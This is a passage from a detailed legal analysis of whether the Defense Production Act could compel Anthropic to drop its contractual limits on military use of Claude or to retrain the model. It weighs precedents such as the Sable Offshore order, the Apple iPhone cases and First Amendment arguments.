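Trump's October 2026 memorandum on oil is similar. He declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defense, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the memorandum authorizes purchases and financial support but names no projects. A month earlier, Trump had expanded the Interior Department's authority over energy projects under the act, according to *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues* (Fernandez, 2026). That change determined which officials may use the act but did not itself order a company to do anything.

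Munitions are the most interesting comparison because the military needed them badly. The war with Iran had strained American stockpiles, and in *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump found that production bottlenecks might threaten the national defense. He told Hegseth to arrange "voluntary agreements and plans of action", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026), though he could have used compulsory orders. Such agreements let competitors work together with some protection from antitrust law. The Pentagon can still put priority ratings on its munitions contracts, but Trump's main new measure under the act depended on the manufacturers' consent.

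### Sable Offshore, a company that asked for its order

The most important Title I order of 2026 went to Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company. Its pipeline system near Santa Barbara, California, had been shut since a 2015 spill, and state regulators were blocking its reopening. On 13 March, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the company to restore operations. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) put the potential output at about 50,000 barrels a day and said the oil would reduce the region's dependence on foreign crude. Sable restarted the next day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026).

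The government ordered Sable to produce and move oil at the company's own request and against California's wishes. Sable's lawyers wrote to the Energy Department in December 2025 asking for an order that would require the company to operate, because they believed it would override California law. The company needed the help, as its market value had fallen from about $3.2 billion to $600 million, according to a report that Dodge and Tucker cite.

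No Title I order issued in 2026 is known to have made an unwilling company produce or supply anything. The Sable order still matters to Anthropic because of the legal reasoning behind it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) on 3 March, four days after Anthropic's deadline passed.

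The office concluded that the President may allocate "productive capacity itself", and so may compel production. It reasoned that he may allocate services as well as materials, and that the act's broad definition of services includes production. This was its answer to the objection that to "allocate" something means to distribute what already exists. The office added that the President can decide the manner and conditions of the allocation.

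This reasoning would be easy to adapt to AI. The same definition extends to critical technology, so the government could call model training a service and allocate it. The Office of Legal Counsel also thought that courts probably could not review the President's judgment that an order is necessary, because Congress left him to decide what he "shall deem" necessary or appropriate. If so, Anthropic could dispute what the act permits but not whether the Pentagon needed Claude.

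The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges. Its central step is also open to doubt, because it turns a power to distribute work into a power to demand new work. Dodge and his co-author Todd Tucker both support the act but disagree on this point. Dodge is skeptical that the act lets the government "dragoon" companies in this way, while Tucker reads it as broad enough to require new or converted production.

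### What the courts have said

Judges have generally upheld the act, but usually in cases where the company welcomed the order or had at least obeyed it. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft maker over jets that arrived late because military work had come first during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court sided with the manufacturer and said Congress meant to give the executive branch "great flexibility" over priorities, a statement the Office of Legal Counsel quotes. But the manufacturer had cited the government's demands to excuse its delays and had not asked the court to free it from those demands.

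The office also relied on two rulings about meatpacking. In April 2020, at the industry's request, Trump invoked Title I to keep meat plants open during the pandemic. When people sued Tyson Foods over workers' COVID-19 infections, the company cited the federal action in its defense, and trial judges in Texas and Tennessee accepted that the act could displace state law. The Texas judge thought the President could require plants to stay open. But in a related case, *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a federal appeals court found that the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but never ordered it to. The meatpacking cases are therefore poor evidence that the government can force a company to produce against its will.

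The Sable order has divided judges in California. In April, state judge Donna Geck refused to lift an injunction against the restart, rejecting the company's argument that the order let it sidestep state law (*Sable Offshore's Federal Defense Falls Flat in Santa Barbara Court*, Santa Barbara Independent, 2026). In July, federal judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's lawsuit over permits that Santa Barbara County had denied it, but left the company free to try again. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) explains that Sable had not identified any existing contracts that the government's prioritized contracts would displace. Gee said the act lets the President require companies to accept and perform contracts "in preference to other contracts", and she thought Sable was probably wrong to say that no other contracts were needed.

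Gee did not decide whether the act overrides state law. But her reading of the act would help Anthropic, which could argue that no other customer's order was competing with the Pentagon's.

Judge Stephen Wilson took a much broader view on 19 August, when he upheld the Sable order and ruled that the act implicitly allows the President to override state law. In a passage quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, he wrote that the act gives the President "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry". The government would certainly cite that passage against Anthropic, though Wilson was ruling on California's objections, and Sable was on the government's side. He also fined Sable for restarting parts of the system without the state approval that a 2020 court settlement required, according to Daily Journal's *Judge backs federal authority over Sable pipeline but fines company $1.45M*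 (2026).

California immediately appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Lawyers told Goldberg they could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the act overrides state laws on energy projects. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department attorney, said the government's new interpretation deserves no deference, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. The Ninth Circuit's interpretation of the act would also bind the federal court in San Francisco where Anthropic brought its lawsuit.

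## Could the act remove the usage limits from Anthropic's contract?

Under the milder and more likely of the two demands, Anthropic would have kept supplying the same Claude model and lost only its contractual right to forbid two uses of it. Whether the act allows such an order depends partly on whether Claude without those restrictions is the product Anthropic already sells or a new one.

Nobody has had to argue this in court. The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein worked out what each side would probably say. The government's argument would go roughly like this:

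1. The act covers AI.
2. Claude without the restrictions is the same model, with the same weights and the same capabilities.
3. The order would therefore change only the terms on which Anthropic supplies it.
4. The President can change those terms, because he may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense requires.

Anthropic would probably answer:

1. The restrictions are part of the service it sells.
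2. It sells Claude to nobody without them, so the Pentagon is asking for a new product.
3. The act does not clearly let the government demand a product that a company does not offer.

Charlie Bullock thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably gives the government an edge. Joel Dodge expected the government to lose, and told Grantham-Philips that such an order "seems very out of bounds under the text of the law".

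The government's safest claim is that the act covers AI. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) reached the same conclusion five years before the dispute. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought the government was reasonably likely to use Title I on AI at some point. They found two public objections to Biden's reporting order legally dubious: that the act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. But they declined to estimate how any particular use of the act would fare in court, because too much would depend on the details. The other premises concern those details.

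### Is it the same model?

The government's best evidence on this point came from Anthropic. In the company's lawsuit over the supply chain label, its sworn evidence led the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to call the usage policy a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot technically enforce. That finding helped Anthropic in the lawsuit, because a company with no control over a deployed model would have difficulty sabotaging it. In a case about the Defense Production Act, the same finding would help the government, because if the restrictions exist only in a contract, the Pentagon can delete them without changing the model.

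*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) argues that developers build safety into models like Claude through training, and that removing it produces "a fundamentally different system". This is true of trained behavior, but the two usage restrictions are in the contract, so the argument works only against an order to retrain the model.

The three lawyers also report that OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, built similar protections into its technical design. If so, OpenAI would be better placed than Anthropic to resist an order to remove them, because complying would mean re-engineering its product, and limits that exist only in a contract are the easiest for the government to remove.

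The government has made its position harder to defend, though. At a hearing in May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the federal appeals court in Washington that there could be "red line" restrictions in the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If so, deleting the contract terms would not give the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude. The government could hardly tell one court that the limits exist only in the contract while telling another that Anthropic may have hidden them in the model. Swingle raised this only as a possibility, however, and the District Court later found very little in the Pentagon's record to explain such fears. On the evidence so far, the government is right that the model would be the same.

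### Can a contract term be part of a product?

Anthropic's best reply is that a software company sells permission to use its software, so the scope of that permission is part of what the customer buys. A company might charge businesses ten times what it charges students for the same program. The student license does not allow commercial work, and most people would consider the two licenses different products. On this view, Claude with the two restrictions and Claude without them are also different products, even though they run on the same weights.

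Anthropic could also argue that the restrictions describe what Claude is fit for. Its lawsuit described the usage policy as excluding applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Emil Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. On this argument, Claude without the restrictions would be a different product, much as a crane rated for 20 tons is a different product from one rated for 10, even though changing the number on the plate does not alter the steel.

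The crane comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons fairly well, since that limit was about reliability, but it fits the limit on mass surveillance less well, because Amodei's main objection there was to gaps in the law.

A more general problem with Anthropic's argument is that it could let a seller avoid much of the act by drafting contract terms as features of the product. A steelmaker that did not want to supply tank production could sell only "steel not for use in tanks" and then say that it did not make ordinary steel. Congress probably did not intend to allow this when it passed the act in 1950.

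The negotiations also make the restrictions look more like ordinary contract terms. Anthropic had already given the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers, and during the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Nobody suggested that these changes made Claude a different product. If Michael is right that Anthropic offered to consider exceptions by telephone, the last two restrictions were also terms it might waive. Anthropic would also need to show that none of its customers, including other government agencies, had Claude without these two restrictions.

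A judge could reasonably rule for either side, but the government has the better argument, particularly on surveillance. A restriction looks more like part of the product the more it depends on what Claude can safely do.

### Products a company does not offer

Even if Claude without the restrictions counts as a new product, Anthropic has to show that the act does not cover new products. Baker found that the wording can support either view. Section 101 lets the President give priority to performance "under contracts or orders", and the word "under" suggests that a contract already exists. The later power to require "acceptance and performance" might apply to any new order, or only to new orders under an existing contract.

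Federal agencies seem to read the act more broadly. Baker cites the websites of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, which "seem to take the view" that companies must accept new contracts even for things they do not ordinarily make. He thinks the language of Obama's 2012 executive order suggests the same. Rozenshtein writes more firmly that the agencies "have taken the broad view". A website, however, is weak evidence of what a statute means. Baker found that the government's regulations could be read either way, and he notes that officials seem to have settled the matter case by case during the pandemic.

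Baker advised Congress to improve the act by stating such a power clearly, along with who bears the liability and risk. He did not say that a court would reject the broad reading. Rozenshtein goes a step further and uses the passage to argue about what the act means now, which is reasonable. He adds that the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when agencies find vast powers in ambiguous statutes.

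The argument about unfamiliar products depends on whether unrestricted Claude is one. Ventilators were plainly unfamiliar to GM, but Claude without the two contract clauses is much closer to what Anthropic already supplies.

Baker's doubt about the word "under" may be more useful to Anthropic. If the priority power covers only orders under existing contracts, the Pentagon could still demand priority for the Claude services it had already bought. Commerce's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let a buyer add a rating to an unrated order, and the supplier must give that order preference from the day it receives the change. But adding a rating moves the order up the queue without changing its existing terms, including the two restrictions.

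### Anthropic's grounds for rejecting a rated order

Two of the grounds for rejection in section 700.13(c) of Commerce's rules might apply to a rated order for unrestricted Claude. One is that the buyer will not meet "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and the other is that the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

The government would have trouble answering both objections at once. If it answers the claim that it wants a new product by saying that only the terms are different, it becomes a buyer refusing the seller's terms, which is a ground for rejecting the order. If it says instead that the restrictions are not really terms of sale, it makes them sound like part of the service, and Anthropic can reply that it does not perform the service without them.

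Anthropic should probably rely on the exception for terms of sale. Commerce wrote a separate exception for "an item not supplied," which suggests that the phrase refers to a different product, not the same product on different terms. Otherwise a supplier could use the item exception whenever a buyer wanted different terms, and there would be little need for the terms exception.

The government might reply that "terms of sale or payment" means commercial matters such as price, credit and delivery. The word "payment" gives this reading some support, but a rule about what the buyer may do with a product is naturally a term of sale too. The government might also argue that Anthropic's terms were not "regularly established", since the company kept changing them for the Pentagon. That would be a good argument about the restrictions Anthropic gave up, but a poor one about the two it kept, which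 had been in the Pentagon's policy from the start. The supplier must also treat its customers alike, so a secret exception for another buyer would damage Anthropic's case.

The Agriculture Department has a similar rule for food and farm supplies, but its wording would be worse for Anthropic. That part of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a supplier reject an order for a service "not capable of being performed", and Anthropic is capable of supplying Claude without two contract clauses. Under Commerce's rule, Anthropic only has to show that it does not perform the service. Commerce's wording predates the dispute. It already appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), and Commerce kept it when it revised the section in 2024.

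This is only the default, however, and Commerce could remove both grounds with one direction. The Commerce Secretary works for the same President as Hegseth. The default would give Anthropic some time and require a second department to take responsibility for the order, but it would not protect the company from an administration determined to go ahead.

But Commerce can remove only the exceptions it created, and it cannot give the President powers that Congress did not. Anthropic could still argue that the act lets the President compel a company to accept orders only to assure their priority, which the Pentagon already had. This argument is better than the one about new products because it works even if Claude without the restrictions is the same product.

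### Whose conditions?

The government could avoid that argument by relying on the allocation power instead. Baker called its language "broad, if not breathtaking". He pointed out that officials and companies had never had reason to test what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean, and suggested that the government ask the Office of Legal Counsel. The office later took a broad view of the power in its opinion on Sable Offshore.

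When the government allocates something on conditions, the conditions usually bind the recipient. A factory might get copper on condition that it makes cartridge cases. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon is the recipient, and it wants the supplier's conditions removed. The government could describe "no restrictions" as a condition it is imposing on Anthropic. The words of the act do not rule this out, but it is a less natural reading.

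Commerce's rules in the eCFR create three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders. An allotment caps how much of something may go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, and can "divert the use of materials, services, or facilities from one purpose to another".

A directive is the most promising of these for the Pentagon, because the rule expressly mentions changing what a service is used for. But diverting a service means moving it from one purpose to another. The Pentagon wanted to add two purposes to the existing ones, which did not require ending or reducing any other use of Claude.

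Commerce would also have difficulty planning an allocation order to remove the limits. Its plan must include the percentages or quantity of capacity or output it will allocate for each purpose, and deleting two contract clauses does not seem to involve an amount of either.

Commerce would also struggle to meet its own test for using the allocation power, since nobody has suggested that Claude was in short supply. The government could argue that unrestricted models on classified systems were scarce, but Hegseth had just told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and xAI's model was expected soon.

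Rozenshtein's view that the allocation language helps the government is reasonable based on the act alone, but Commerce's rules make the government's case considerably weaker. The administration could rewrite those rules, but agencies generally have to follow their own rules until they change them, and new rules written for one company would raise suspicion that the old ones did not allow the order.

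### What an order would change in practice

If the government did issue the order and win, the same model would still run on the same systems. The Pentagon was already physically able to try Claude on either forbidden task, and Anthropic could not have blocked the attempt and might never have learned of it.

The order would change the legal advice. A Pentagon lawyer reviewing a plan to analyze bulk data on Americans would no longer have to check it against Anthropic's contract, only against the law. The order would also have to deal with other companies' contracts, since partners such as Palantir had agreed to the usage policy themselves.

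If Anthropic learned of a forbidden use from a leak or a news report, it could currently object, claim a breach of contract or refuse further business. Under the order, it would probably lose all of these options. In May, Swingle told the appeals court that the company was effectively demanding "an operational veto". Because Anthropic cannot monitor or enforce its usage limits, they give it little power to veto an operation already under way, although they may well affect what officials are willing to approve beforehand.

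The order might also leave Anthropic open to lawsuits if its model contributed to harm. Baker doubts that the act's protection from lawsuits covers tort claims (claims for injury or other harm outside a contract), because Congress did not mention them. His doubt is hard to reconcile with the protection's broad wording, and the Supreme Court accepted in the Agent Orange case that the act can provide a defense. Still, an AI company whose model had helped choose the wrong target could not be sure that the protection would apply.

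The Pentagon would not get everything it wanted either. An order about contract terms would not change Claude's training, so Claude might still refuse some requests. The order would also become less useful as the technology improved. To keep up with its rivals, the Pentagon would need future versions of Claude Gov on the same terms, and each would be a newly trained model. The more an order covered models that did not yet exist, the harder it would be for the Pentagon to argue that it was only asking for an existing product.

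### A drone that must not carry weapons

These arguments are easier to separate with a simpler product. Suppose a company makes a standard survey drone and sells it to farmers, builders and the Army. Every sales contract forbids attaching a weapon because the company has never tested how the drone flies with one, though nothing in the drone itself prevents a buyer from doing so. The Army then places a rated order for 500 more drones without that clause.

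The company would struggle to argue that these are new drones, since the same factory would make them from the same parts. It could at first reject the order because the Army would not accept terms that every other customer accepts, but Commerce could remove that ground for rejection. The dispute would then be about what the act lets the government do with a product that the company is otherwise willing to sell.

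Now suppose the factory can make only 500 drones a month and farmers have ordered all of them. The government would have a strong case for taking the drones first. If priority orders could not solve the shortage, it might also have a case for allocating the factory's output. But it would still need another reason to delete the clause about weapons, because the Army could have all 500 drones with the clause in place.

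Claude on a Pentagon system is much like one of these drones, because Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off after delivery. Anthropic would therefore probably do better to concede that the product is the same. It could then argue that the act lets the government decide who gets Claude first, and perhaps how much they get, but does not let the government rewrite the terms of a sale when nothing is in short supply.

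## Could the act force Anthropic to retrain Claude?

An order to retrain Claude would make Anthropic do new research, while an order about contract terms would mostly change paperwork. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the company cannot edit a deployed Claude model. It would therefore have to train a replacement.

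*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) describes how this training works. Anthropic's employees write a "constitution", a long document about the values and character they want Claude to have. Claude uses it to produce practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic trains the model on the results. Researchers must judge whether the model refuses too much or too little, and when to stop training. Anthropic has not published the technical details of its current process, and it is unclear what Claude Gov's constitution contains.

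Suppose the Pentagon gave Claude Gov 1,000 test prompts about surveillance and targeting, and it refused 50. An order might require Anthropic to deliver a model that refused none. The Pentagon already tests each new model with prompts that imitate real work, so it could check the result. Nobody has shown that Claude Gov refuses such tasks, though Özden infers that it probably could refuse them.

Training away Claude's refusals would not make it more reliable with autonomous weapons, and might make it less reliable. Lee and colleagues warn that a model without its safety training would behave unpredictably.

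### Whether training is a "service"

The government's textual argument combines the allocation power with the broad definition of services in the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*. If the President designated large language models as a critical technology, each Claude model would be a "critical technology item". Training a new one would then be a service because it is part of the item's "development". The President could allocate that service on condition that Anthropic train a Claude without safeguards.

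The government could probably persuade a court that training is a service, but it would have more trouble justifying an order to retrain Claude. The definition of services covers what the President may allocate, but it does not give him a separate power to make a company begin a service it has never offered. He would need a court to read "allocate" as broadly as the Office of Legal Counsel did in its Sable opinion. Rozenshtein thinks the government could make the argument about development but doubts that courts would accept it.

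In one respect, the allocation power fits retraining better than it fits the contract demand, because retraining would use scarce resources (Anthropic's computing capacity and its researchers' time) and deleting two clauses would not. Commerce could, for example, reserve a fifth of the company's training capacity for military models for six months, and its rules require an allocation plan to specify that kind of quantity. The government could also cite a Senate committee's 1950 description of diverting an industry from one type of product to another.

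However, the government would also have to impose the design as a condition of the allocation, because reserving the capacity would not determine what Anthropic had to build with it. Korean War officials limited what companies could make with scarce metal, but that is different from ordering a company to invent something.

Anthropic's argument about new products is also much stronger here than against the contract demand, because retraining would change Claude's weights and behavior, while removing two contract clauses would leave the model the same. The exception for "an item not supplied" in Commerce's rules easily covers a model that does not exist yet. Even if Commerce removed that exception, Anthropic would still have Baker's point about the act's lack of clear words.

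The government's best answer is Claude Gov, which Anthropic has already trained to refuse less than the commercial model. Government lawyers could describe a further version as more of the same service, and the President could easily find the company "capable" of providing it. The argument is serious, but Anthropic chose which refusals to relax in Claude Gov, and Özden quotes its statement that the models went through the same safety testing as every other Claude. Selling a model with some refusals relaxed does not put Anthropic in the business of selling one without its remaining safeguards.

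### What the government could require of researchers

The act's priority and acceptance powers exclude contracts of employment, so the Pentagon would have to address its order to Anthropic and leave the company to find the staff. This would hardly matter in most factories, where a manager can usually replace a worker who refuses a job, but training Claude depends more on particular people. According to Özden, the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution. If she declined to write another for the Pentagon, Anthropic could dismiss her or give the work to someone else, but the government could not use these powers to make her do it.

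Using the allocation power on one researcher's services would probably fail too, because an order to do full-time research at a company's direction closely resembles a contract of employment.

A researcher might also stay at Anthropic and do the job badly. The act punishes willful disobedience, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone had deliberately stopped training too early, because the right time to stop is a matter of judgment.

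The Pentagon should also worry that a model trained by unwilling researchers under threat of prosecution could have hidden flaws. Emil Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which supported the supply chain label, warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The District Court found little to support that fear about the models in use, but it would be more reasonable to fear this of a model trained under threat.

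### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

A court might also ask whether Congress meant to give the President so much power over product design in such general language. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt.

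The U.S. Supreme Court decided the most recent major case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), four days before Hegseth's ultimatum. It ruled 6–3 that Trump could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. The government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

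Rozenshtein cites the ruling as an application of the major questions doctrine, which might help Anthropic. But only three of the six justices in the majority, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. The main dissent argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous", so Anthropic could not assume that a majority would apply it to an order about military AI.

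Roberts's discussion of the doctrine would help both sides. He refused to make an exception for emergency laws, and he treated the lack of precedent for the tariffs as a point against the government. But he accepted that Congress may intend to give the President considerable flexibility on national security.

The two sides would probably disagree about whether retraining Claude is a major question. The government expected the tariffs to cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and an order to one company would involve far less money. Anthropic would answer that the court should look at the power the President is claiming, because if he can order this, he can tell any AI developer in the country how its models must behave. Roberts gives Anthropic some support, since he considered the significance of the authority Trump had asserted as well as the size of the tariffs.

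The government would still be in a stronger position than in the tariff case. The 1977 law does not mention tariffs, and the government based its argument on two words, "regulate" and "importation", separated by 16 others. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the President allocate services and make companies perform contracts. Tariffs are also taxes, a power the Constitution gives to Congress, and Congress has shared that power only explicitly and with strict limits. No similar tradition reserves the design of military products to Congress. Rozenshtein calls the act "an explicit economic-direction statute", but adds that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

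The part of the tariff opinion that all six justices joined may be more useful to Anthropic than the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court noted that Congress had listed nine actions in the 1977 law without mentioning tariffs, and inferred that Congress would have named such a distinctive power if it had meant to grant it. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act similarly mentions performance, acceptance and allocation, but not design. It covers "development" only through the definition of services.

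No president had ever read the law as granting a tariff power, and the six justices also treated that as strong evidence that it did not. No president is known to have used the Defense Production Act to make an unwilling company redesign its product.

The justices also rejected an argument that the government might adapt to Claude. The government had argued that because the 1977 law lets the President block imports completely, it must also allow the milder step of taxing them. The justices answered that a tax is a different kind of measure. Government lawyers might similarly argue that if the President can claim all of Anthropic's computing capacity, he can also dictate the behavior of one model. Anthropic could reply that taking a company's capacity and designing its product are also different kinds of measures.

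If the act did not authorize the order, the President would have little other legal authority for it. Lee and colleagues cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

### The Apple cases

Rozenshtein thinks the closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones, which courts considered in two main cases.

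The first was a drug case in Brooklyn. Federal agents had seized an iPhone 5s from a man named Jun Feng and could not get past its passcode. Apple told them it could unlock the phone and would if a court lawfully ordered it to, as it had in at least 70 earlier cases. The government asked for such an order under the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein wanted to hear from Apple first, and the company began to object. Feng pleaded guilty in the meantime, but the government still wanted the phone opened.

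Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, refused the government's request to make Apple help on 29 February 2016. He held that the All Writs Act only fills gaps and does not let courts grant everything that Congress has not forbidden. Congress had considered but not passed legislation that would have given the government what it wanted. He also considered how closely Apple was connected to the crime, how much work the order would impose on it, and whether imposing that work was necessary. He concluded that none of these factors justified making Apple help.

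The other case followed an attack in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people. The FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of the attackers had used, but Apple had no ready means of unlocking it. On 16 February 2016 a federal court in California ordered Apple to create software that would defeat the phone's security features. ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software* reports that Apple asked the court to withdraw the order, arguing mainly that the All Writs Act didn't give the government the power to compel this work and that making the company write software would violate its right to free speech. In March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and the government dropped the case, so the judge never ruled on Apple's objections.

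Forced retraining resembles the San Bernardino order, which required Apple to build software that would undo its own safeguards. But the ruling Rozenshtein quotes comes from a Brooklyn case in which Apple already knew how to unlock the phone. The ruling is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that judges will stop the government from making a company work against its own product.

Rozenshtein acknowledges that Orenstein's reasons also apply less well to the Defense Production Act. Orenstein thought the government was asking the court for a power that Congress had declined to give. The Defense Production Act does give the President a power to compel, and the dispute would be about how far that power extends. The act does not require judges to consider the burden on a supplier or the supplier's connection to the problem. Orenstein's reasoning carries over best where he refuses to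 treat a general power as permission for everything Congress has not ruled out.

### Whether training is speech

Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to retrain Claude would violate the First Amendment. Özden, then a Cornell law student, based this argument on *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for gay couples, because the sites would express a message she rejected.

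Özden argues that Anthropic likewise expresses its values when it writes Claude's constitution. Training is also expressive, in Özden's view, because people have to decide how best to instill those values. The model's weights are the finished work, as the website was in *303 Creative*. An order to write a new constitution and train a new Claude on it would therefore force Anthropic to create an expressive work it disagrees with.

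Özden assumes that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting the constitution, and says Michael had openly identified the constitution as the problem. That assumption does not hold for the contract demand, which Anthropic could have met without changing the model. But the argument applies to an order to retrain, and it is strongest where the order would require a person to write moral principles she rejects.

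The compelled-speech argument is weaker for the weights than for Claude's constitution. In *303 Creative*, Colorado had agreed in advance that the websites were expressive, so the justices did not have to decide how to distinguish expression from an ordinary product. The government would not agree to that about Claude and would argue that the weights are a working part of a machine. Apple's opponents made a similar argument about software in the San Bernardino case. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of Greg Clayborn* (2016), filed on behalf of the victims in support of the government, argued that the order lawfully compelled "commercial speech in the form of functional code".

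Anthropic told the Pentagon that its limits on Claude's use reflected how its models behave and fail, which sounds like an engineering reason. But the District Court also quotes Anthropic's statement that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The second reason would help a free speech claim more. The surveillance limit is probably the better example for that claim, because it depends less on how reliable Claude is.

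The government could improve its chances by ordering Anthropic to deliver a model that completes 1,000 listed tasks, instead of giving an order about values, such as to train Claude to approve of mass surveillance. The list of tasks would be closer to an ordinary performance standard and would not mention Anthropic's views. Özden expects courts to be more lenient toward a neutral rule, even if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Such a rule would probably face "intermediate scrutiny", a test that the government can often pass if it has an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech.

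The Supreme Court came closest to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. It recognized that a company can express itself by using algorithms to select and arrange other people's posts. But, as Rozenshtein notes, several justices questioned how far this protection extends. In a separate opinion, Barrett asked whether it would still apply if a company left the judgments to an AI system. Özden's emphasis on the decisions researchers make during training is a good answer to her concern, but no majority of the Court has decided whether those decisions are protected.

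Another version of the free speech argument treats Claude's answers as Anthropic's speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and others made this argument in a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Özden points out that the argument might not stop an order under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon could tell Anthropic to retrain Claude and hand over the weights, then run the model itself. The answers would then arguably no longer be Anthropic's speech.

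Protecting training as speech, however, would make it harder to ban dangerous training. Özden imagines a company whose robot bodyguards are too quick to kill. A law against training civilian AI to kill people would have to meet "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws pass. Congress could instead ban robots from killing people and let companies decide how to prevent it. But if training had no protection, Congress could require every AI model to praise the current President, which Özden thinks would be worse. A judge might agree and still prefer to decide the case on the wording of the act, without settling how the First Amendment applies to a whole industry.

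### How a lawsuit would probably go

If Anthropic complied under protest while seeking a temporary restraining order, as Rozenshtein and Bullock expect, it might have to assign a team and reserve computing capacity for the retraining.

The time needed for training would help Anthropic. The Pentagon could start relying on new contract terms the same day, but it would have to wait for a new model. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. If a judge acted as quickly on an order to retrain, the ruling might come before Anthropic had a retrained model to deliver.

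To win early relief, Anthropic would normally have to show that it was likely to win the case and would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The government might argue that no harm would occur until the Pentagon used the new model. Anthropic could answer that it would never recover the lost research time. If Özden is right about training, forcing the company to write the new constitution would already be an injury.

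A judge would probably start with the act, because courts try not to decide constitutional questions when a narrower ground is available. The First Amendment could still affect the outcome indirectly, because when a statute is unclear, judges sometimes choose the reading that avoids a serious constitutional problem. Here, that would be the reading that does not authorize forced retraining.

Courts would give the government some deference on national security. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon about what the military needs, but they have less reason to defer on the meaning of "allocate." Lin wrote that courts owe the government deference on national security but cannot simply accept its reading of the First Amendment. She took the second point from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), though the government won that case, partly because the Supreme Court respected its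 assessment of the danger from terrorist groups.

Lin's ruling would give Anthropic only limited help against an order under the act. Lee and colleagues expected the lawsuit to test the government's power to compel companies under the act, but Anthropic had no such order to challenge. Lin decided the First Amendment claim on the ground that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and she did not rule on its other free speech theories. Her March injunction also allowed the government to take any lawful step available to it on 27 February, so Anthropic would have had to bring a new challenge to an order under the act.

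## How the threat figured in the collapse of the talks

Hegseth never gave Anthropic an order under the act, so his threat could matter only by changing how the two sides negotiated. The main record of the negotiations is the emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Most of them became public on 30 June 2026 in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

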